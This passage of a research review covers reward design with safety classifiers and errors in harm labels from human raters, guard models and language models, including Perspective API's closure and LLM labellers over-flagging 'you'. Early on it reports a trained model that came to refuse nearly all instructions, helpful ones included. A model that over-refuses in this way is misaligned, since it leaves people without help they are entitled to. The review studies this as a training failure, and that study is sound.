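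Ball and Haupt also trained models on the distance term alone. The three larger models became less harmful and stayed about as helpful, according to GPT-4.1, which seems to contradict the Qwen team's result with a guard-only reward. The prompts may explain the difference. Ball and Haupt included 3,000 harmless instructions whose ordinary answers already scored close to zero for harm, so refusing them could hardly increase the reward. The Qwen team's guard-only training had no such prompts.

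This protection failed for the smallest model, which ended up refusing nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A weak classifier also made a larger model less helpful. When the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard 2, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, its scores showed that helpfulness had fallen for all but the largest of the models trained with Llama Guard 2.

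### Taking the filter away

Ball and Haupt measured harm only with the filter running, so their results do not show how safe the trained models would be without it. Their theorem shows why the reward would be wrong for training a model to be used without the filter. When no response can be blocked, the value of the system is *U*₀(*t*) at every score.

The table shows the difference with invented values, *U*₀(*t*) = 1 − 2*t* and *U*₁(*t*) = 0.4*t* − 0.2, which satisfy all three assumptions with a threshold of 0.5.

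| Score, *t* | Value if shown, *U*₀ | Value if blocked, *U*₁ | System with filter | System without filter | Distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (clearly safe) | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (borderline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 (clearly unsafe) | −0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.80 | 0.4 |

A borderline response is the worst outcome with the filter. Once the filter is removed, a clearly unsafe response is the worst, because *U*₀ never rises with the score and so is lowest at the highest score. The distance term still gives that response the same reward as a clearly safe one, and above the threshold it trains the model toward higher scores when it should train it toward lower ones.

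Another of Ball and Haupt's experiments shows that this can happen in practice. They used a second classifier score to sort the prompts, and for unsafe prompts they rewarded responses that looked more unsafe, reasoning that the filter would catch these more easily. The 14-billion-parameter model became less likely to refuse, and the number of responses the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305. Without the filter, users would have received those 305 responses too. Some unsafe responses still got past it, including advice on cheating in a mathematics exam, and average harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27 even with the filter running.

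Below the threshold, the distance term equals 0.5 − *t*, which falls as the response becomes more likely to be harmful, as it should. The simplest repair for a model that will run alone is to use 0.5 − *t* at every score. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average, the constant 0.5 makes no difference, and the reward becomes

*R* = *u* − λ*t*

where λ sets how much safety counts. The helpfulness score is still necessary, because −λ*t* on its own has the same weakness as Qwen's guard-only reward and gives a refusal and a safe, helpful answer nearly the same score. But in a sum, a helpful enough answer can outweigh a high probability of harm, so λ has to be large. Qwen's cap of −10 and OpenAI's multiplication are two ways of preventing that trade.

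The formula also suggests a reason to use the classifier's score instead of only its verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a guard-only reward treats a response that scores 0.49 the same as one that scores 0.01. If the scores are calibrated, the first response is 49 times as likely to be harmful, and no filter will block it at deployment.

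## Errors in harm labels from raters, guard models and language models, 2023 to 2026

Guard models, and general-purpose language models prompted to label text, handle context and indirect wording far better than the classifiers of 2020 did. But understanding a text doesn't settle whether it is harmful, because definitions of harm vary between people and between written policies. The newer models also make systematic errors that can go unnoticed in the usual accuracy scores.

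### How far raters disagree

Most labelled datasets have three to five raters for each item, too few to show how opinion is divided. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

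A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert label was unsafe and the majority vote was safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. This suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard, which is plausible because they also write the guidelines that raters follow. A classifier trained on the majority vote would learn to pass much of what these experts would block. The 34% applies only to this set, because the researchers chose provocative conversations and balanced safe and unsafe ones.

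When a majority vote decides the label, the size of the panel affects how often a minority's view prevails. Suppose a third of people would call a certain reply unsafe. A panel of three has a 26% chance of labelling it unsafe, a panel of five has a 21% chance, and a panel of 104 would almost never do so. A small panel's label therefore depends partly on who happened to rate the reply. Training on the share of raters who objected, as Wulczyn and colleagues did in 2016, preserves the minority's objection, which a large panel's majority vote would almost always discard.

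Whether a minority rater's label should count depends on why the rater disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. A rater may have misunderstood the task, for instance by judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. The policy may be unclear, for instance if it bans "offensive language" without saying whether a history lesson may quote some. Or raters may have different values. Better training for raters fixes misunderstandings, and clearer wording fixes an unclear policy, but a difference in values requires somebody to decide whose view counts. Majority voting treats all three causes alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that an unclear policy and a difference in values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying the policy means taking a side.

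Researchers have tried to find out why raters disagree by fitting a small, readable model to each rater's labels. The model predicts the labels from which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in the text, so it shows which concepts lead one rater but not another to answer "unsafe". In tests on language models acting as raters, these models predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their own data cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

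*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting usually favours a Western, white and male point of view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that this matters most in hate speech, because the majority may be wrong in a consistent direction when few of the raters belong to the group that a statement targets.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the voting rule affects a trained model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's. People rating the same response disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting even a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. Agreement was also low within each group, with Krippendorff's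 alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so recruiting a more balanced panel would leave much of the disagreement in place.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of that gain may come from having more training data, since there were 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses and keeping them all gave about three times as many examples. The result supports keeping individual ratings, but it doesn't show how much the minority's views contributed.

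### One guard model under two policies

Guard models give consistent answers, but each applies the policy implied by its training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much this policy matters. Qwen3Guard labels text "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the context or application. The operator can count such text as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). The table gives F1 scores for recognising harmful prompts in two public test sets, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set.

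| F1 on harmful prompts (%) | Aegis | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, strict | 90.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion, loose | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 69.0 | 80.5 |

The top two rows come from the same model, so ability cannot explain the differences between them. The people who labelled Aegis counted most borderline prompts as harmful, and those who labelled OpenAI's set did not. Among the other guard models, WildGuard does well on Aegis but is too restrictive for OpenAI's set, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma do well on OpenAI's set but are too permissive for Aegis. A guard model's F1 on a public test therefore partly measures whether its makers agreed with the test's makers about what counts as harmful.

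The same problem affects the headline averages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 4-billion-parameter guard an average of 89.3% on seven English prompt tests, using whichever setting scored better on each test. Its figures average 85.6% with the strict setting throughout and 86.2% with the loose one, both slightly below the 87.0% of a rival guard, PolyGuard. A developer labelling a training corpus has no correct labels to show which setting suits it, so the lower averages are the more realistic guide.

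The Qwen team labeled a text "controversial" when two models trained on different mixtures of data disagreed about whether it was safe. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in training was enough to move some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. They split their training data in half, trained one model on each half with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changes with the mixture of training data. People may often disagree about these texts too, but the method doesn't measure human disagreement.

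Qwen models helped to label the training data by voting, and the resulting labels had an F1 above 90% on a small human-labelled set. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps any that the models share.

The two settings differ much less on responses than on prompts. Across seven English response tests, changing the setting moved the 4-billion-parameter guard's F1 by at most 5.3 points, compared with 14.5 on prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some test-makers let a risky prompt through and trust the chatbot to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it. If that is right, a developer can avoid some of this disagreement by labelling only responses. The 2020 baked-in method could not rely on response labels alone, because it also replaced the response whenever the classifier flagged the user's message.

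### Errors that depend on the language

A guard model trained mostly on English can lose most of its ability to detect harm when the text is in another language. The Qwen team used RTP-LX, a set of prompts in many languages, to compare guard models.

| F1 on RTP-LX prompts (%) | English | Spanish | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
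| NemoGuard, 8 billion | 95.4 | 78.1 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 91.2 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose | 74.8 | 77.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

If every prompt that WildGuard flagged in Arabic was harmful, a score of 17.3% means it found fewer than one in ten of the harmful prompts. A developer who used it to clean a multilingual corpus would remove most of the harmful English text and leave most of the harmful Arabic text. A model trained on that corpus might be safe only in some languages, and English tests would not reveal this. WildGuard's drop was smaller on a test of responses, from 74.5% to 44.4%.

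Multilingual training data largely closes the gap, as the rows for PolyGuard and the strict Qwen3Guard show. The Qwen team obtained much of its data by machine translation into 15 other languages. But changing from the strict to the loose policy setting lowers Qwen3Guard's score by 17 points in English and by 45 in Arabic, so a developer who chose the loose setting because it worked well on English text could miss a lot of harmful text in some other languages.

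A classifier can also flag too much text in one language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. In a random sample of European tweets, the median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. German speakers might have written more toxic tweets, so the researchers translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The median fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

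The higher German scores were probably not caused by machine translation softening the insults. Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation into English, and when Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia articles showed the same bias. A few exact scores also recurred often, and the ten most common made up more than 10% of all scores for the German tweets, which suggests a fault in the model. No particular word or character explained it, and researchers outside Google could not inspect the model to find the cause.

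Nogara and colleagues estimate that a moderator would remove on average about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation, and ten times as many at a threshold of 0.7. Filters for training data can use much lower thresholds. At 0.05, the lowest that Welbl and colleagues tried on English web pages, a filter would delete more than half of the tweets from German-speaking countries and fewer than half of those from the rest of Europe. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that showed the opposite error in Hindi, where an abusive word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

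### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective on 31 December 2026, so nobody will be able to check after that whether it ever fixed the German scores. It stopped considering access requests in February and is not helping users move to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Researchers had come to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, of which 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. One of their complaints is that Jigsaw kept retraining the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded insults change, but the same text could get a different score from one year to the next, and users often had no way of knowing.

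Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text. The 2020 *RealToxicityPrompts* collection had 21,744 toxic prompts under its published scores but 11,676 under scores from February 2023. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it. In HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models for toxicity, rescoring the same outputs changed 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

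The expected maximum toxicity of a method published only a few months earlier fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. Comparing new scores with another paper's old ones could therefore show an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update. For the same reason, the Perspective scores that Welbl and colleagues published in 2021 cannot be compared directly with those that Li and colleagues published in 2025. Comparisons within one paper are safer if the researchers scored all the text at about the same time.

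Hartmann and colleagues also dispute what the scores meant, citing documentation in which Jigsaw reports normalising them against a set of comments that was half toxic. If so, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity only in a collection where half the texts are toxic. If 2% are toxic, the odds become (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.048, a chance of about 5%. A score of 0.9 would mean about 16%. Calibration on a balanced set therefore gives little protection against false positives in a pretraining corpus.

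Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and the published documentation did not mention this. A developer who used it to filter whole web pages would have judged each page by its opening lines.

The most serious criticism is that researchers used Perspective both to train models and to evaluate them, as in the tests of Quark. Abuse that Perspective misses in training then goes undetected in the test too. Its false positives can even improve a model's score, because if Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training data and the model stops writing it.

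To preserve some of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with those scores, but they cannot use them to score a new language model's output. The obvious replacements for Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. Guard models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful.

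*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper and did not test any replacement for Perspective. It notes that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than most companies do about their tools, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its competitors. It recommends using models with downloadable weights, recording the exact version and prompt, and getting human labels for new evaluations where possible. A developer who follows this advice can repeat the labelling later, but the labels will contain the same errors.

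### Language models that take "you" as a sign of toxicity

Many researchers who used Perspective will probably turn to general-purpose language models, which can label text by any definition in the prompt. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that these models often mistake addressing someone for attacking them.

The study used 1,251,487 comments from news sites, which crowd-workers had labelled after seeing each comment on its own. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments did. The main labeller, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions, and flagged 22% of a sample of the comments. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the raters had called non-toxic, broken down by how often "you", "your" or a similar word appeared.

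| Non-toxic comments flagged (%) | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5 | 51.5 |
| Detoxify | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| One crowd-worker, judged against the other raters | 5.9 | 10.0 |

Longer comments contain more of every word, but the pattern held among comments of similar length. It also held among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong. Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more.

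People who address each other may also argue more, so the table alone doesn't show that the word "you" itself matters. Yue and Vance therefore replaced "you" with "they" or "them", changed related words to match, and had the models label both versions. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". The label for "You're lecturing a fence post" also changed to acceptable when "You're" was replaced with "They're".

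Across 24,116 sampled comments, replacing a single "you" lowered Haiku's flag rate on non-toxic comments by 4.8 percentage points. Replacing two lowered it by 8.7 points, three by 13.0, and four or more by 12.0. The reverse change, from "they" to "you", raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6% on clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion.

The pronoun is therefore one cause of the gap, but the 12-point drop is less than a third of the 39 points in the table. The rest presumably comes from things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement or a sharp question, which stay in the comment after the pronoun changes. No human raters scored the rewritten comments, so a small part of the effect could also be a real difference in how insulting they are.

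Some of the "false" positives may be the raters' mistakes. One comment that no rater called toxic told another user, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Many readers would call that an insult. Haiku flagged it but did not flag the version with "they", which is just as unkind about the person. Comparing the versions gives better evidence of a fault than the false-positive rates do, because it doesn't depend on the raters being right.

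The bias changes what a researcher would conclude about online discussions. Replies address people more often than opening comments do. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a discussion contain "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies deep. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the raters' labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. In the sample, changing the pronouns removed two-thirds of the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters'.

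Haiku flagged about three times as many comments as the raters did, which could have exaggerated the problem. So the researchers compared seven language models, five of them with open weights, after setting each to flag as many comments as the raters had. All seven still flagged non-toxic comments that used "you" four or more times at least 3.3 times as often as those that never used it. But the effect on the trend was much smaller, and for Google's Gemma 3 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

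Attempts to improve Haiku's prompt mostly failed. With the original prompt, its trend exceeded the raters' by 1.24 points per level in the sample. Adding an instruction that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased this gap by 0.26, and allowing lengthy reasoning increased it by 0.83. Including the comment that each reply was answering also made the results worse. A developer who added a sentence to the prompt to correct the problem might wrongly assume that it had worked.

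The pattern also appeared on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, although it was weaker when the prompt asked about the specific kind of abuse that the raters had looked for. But when Yue and Vance tested Haiku on chatbot conversations from Xu and colleagues' 2020 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, it flagged harmless messages containing "you" no more often than other harmless messages (the difference was −0.2 points). More than half of the harmless messages there address the other speaker, so perhaps "you" is a weaker sign of confrontation. Haiku still flagged messages with three or more "you"s more often than those with none.

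### Which label errors a model would learn

Whether errors like these damage a trained model depends less on how many there are than on where they fall. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful. Suppose the labeller flags harmful texts at a true-positive rate *t* (its recall) and harmless ones at a false-positive rate *f*, whatever the text is about. The expected label, where "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, is then

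*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

As long as *t* is larger than *f*, *q* rises with *p*, so a text that is more likely to be harmful still has a higher expected label. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, a text with an even chance of being harmful has an expected label of 0.425. A developer who wants to flag every text that is more likely than not to be harmful could train a classifier on these labels and set its threshold at 0.425. The errors make the differences between texts smaller and harder to learn, but they average out with enough examples.

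The result changes if the false-positive rate depends on a feature of the text. The table shows the formula's results using Haiku's false-positive rates for comments that don't contain "you" and comments that contain it four or more times. Recall is assumed to be 65% for both groups, Haiku's overall rate in the sample.

| True probability of harm | Expected label, no "you" | Expected label, four or more |
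|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A harmless comment that contains "you" four times has about the same expected label as a comment without "you" that has a 73% chance of being toxic. No single threshold can correct this, because the expected labels rank the texts in the wrong order. More data doesn't help, because a model only learns more precisely that "you" predicts the label. Haiku's recall is probably higher for comments that contain "you", which would raise the right-hand column further.

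Ordinary validation can easily fail to distinguish random errors from errors concentrated on one group. For example, a labeller might wrongly flag 49,000 of 980,000 harmless texts, where 98,000 of the 980,000 come from one community. If the errors are random, about 4,900 of that community's harmless texts are flagged, or 5%, but if every error falls on that community, half of them are. Precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases because they depend only on the totals.

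Yue and Vance prove the same for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Labels with a kappa of 0.9, far higher than any of the language models achieved, could produce a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level of reply. Across all the labellers they tested, better agreement usually meant less distortion. But among the seven language models, the two that agreed best with the raters distorted the trend most. Of four prompts for Haiku, the one with the best agreement raised kappa from the original prompt's 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the distortion by 0.29 points.

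A standard correction for labelling errors also made the estimated trend less accurate. It divides the measured trend by *t* − *f*, which would recover the true trend if errors were random. For Haiku, it increased a false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

Yue and Vance did not train a language model on the labels, so the effects on training described here are inferences. The effect of filtering is the most certain because it can be calculated from the error rates. A developer who deleted every comment that Haiku flagged would lose about half of the harmless comments with four or more "you"s and about an eighth of those with none. The remaining text would contain fewer comments that address someone directly, and a model trained on it would probably be somewhat worse at direct conversation. Welbl and colleagues' models similarly became worse at predicting the dialect that Perspective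 over-flagged.

Replacing flagged responses with refusals could do more harm, since it might teach the model to refuse when people address it politely. If the labeller's score were used as a reward, the model might learn to avoid saying "you". The strength of these effects is unknown, but Haiku's good result on chatbot conversations suggests they would be weaker in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which mostly use such conversations, than in pretraining on forums and comment sections.

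A developer can check for this kind of error before training by taking texts that people have called harmless and comparing how often the labeller flags those with a given feature and those without it. Yue and Vance also designed a way of choosing which comments people should label. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were usually enough to rule out Haiku's false trend, while 250 were not. That is much less work than labelling a corpus by hand, but these methods only test for features that somebody has thought of, and a word as common as "you" is not an obvious one to test.
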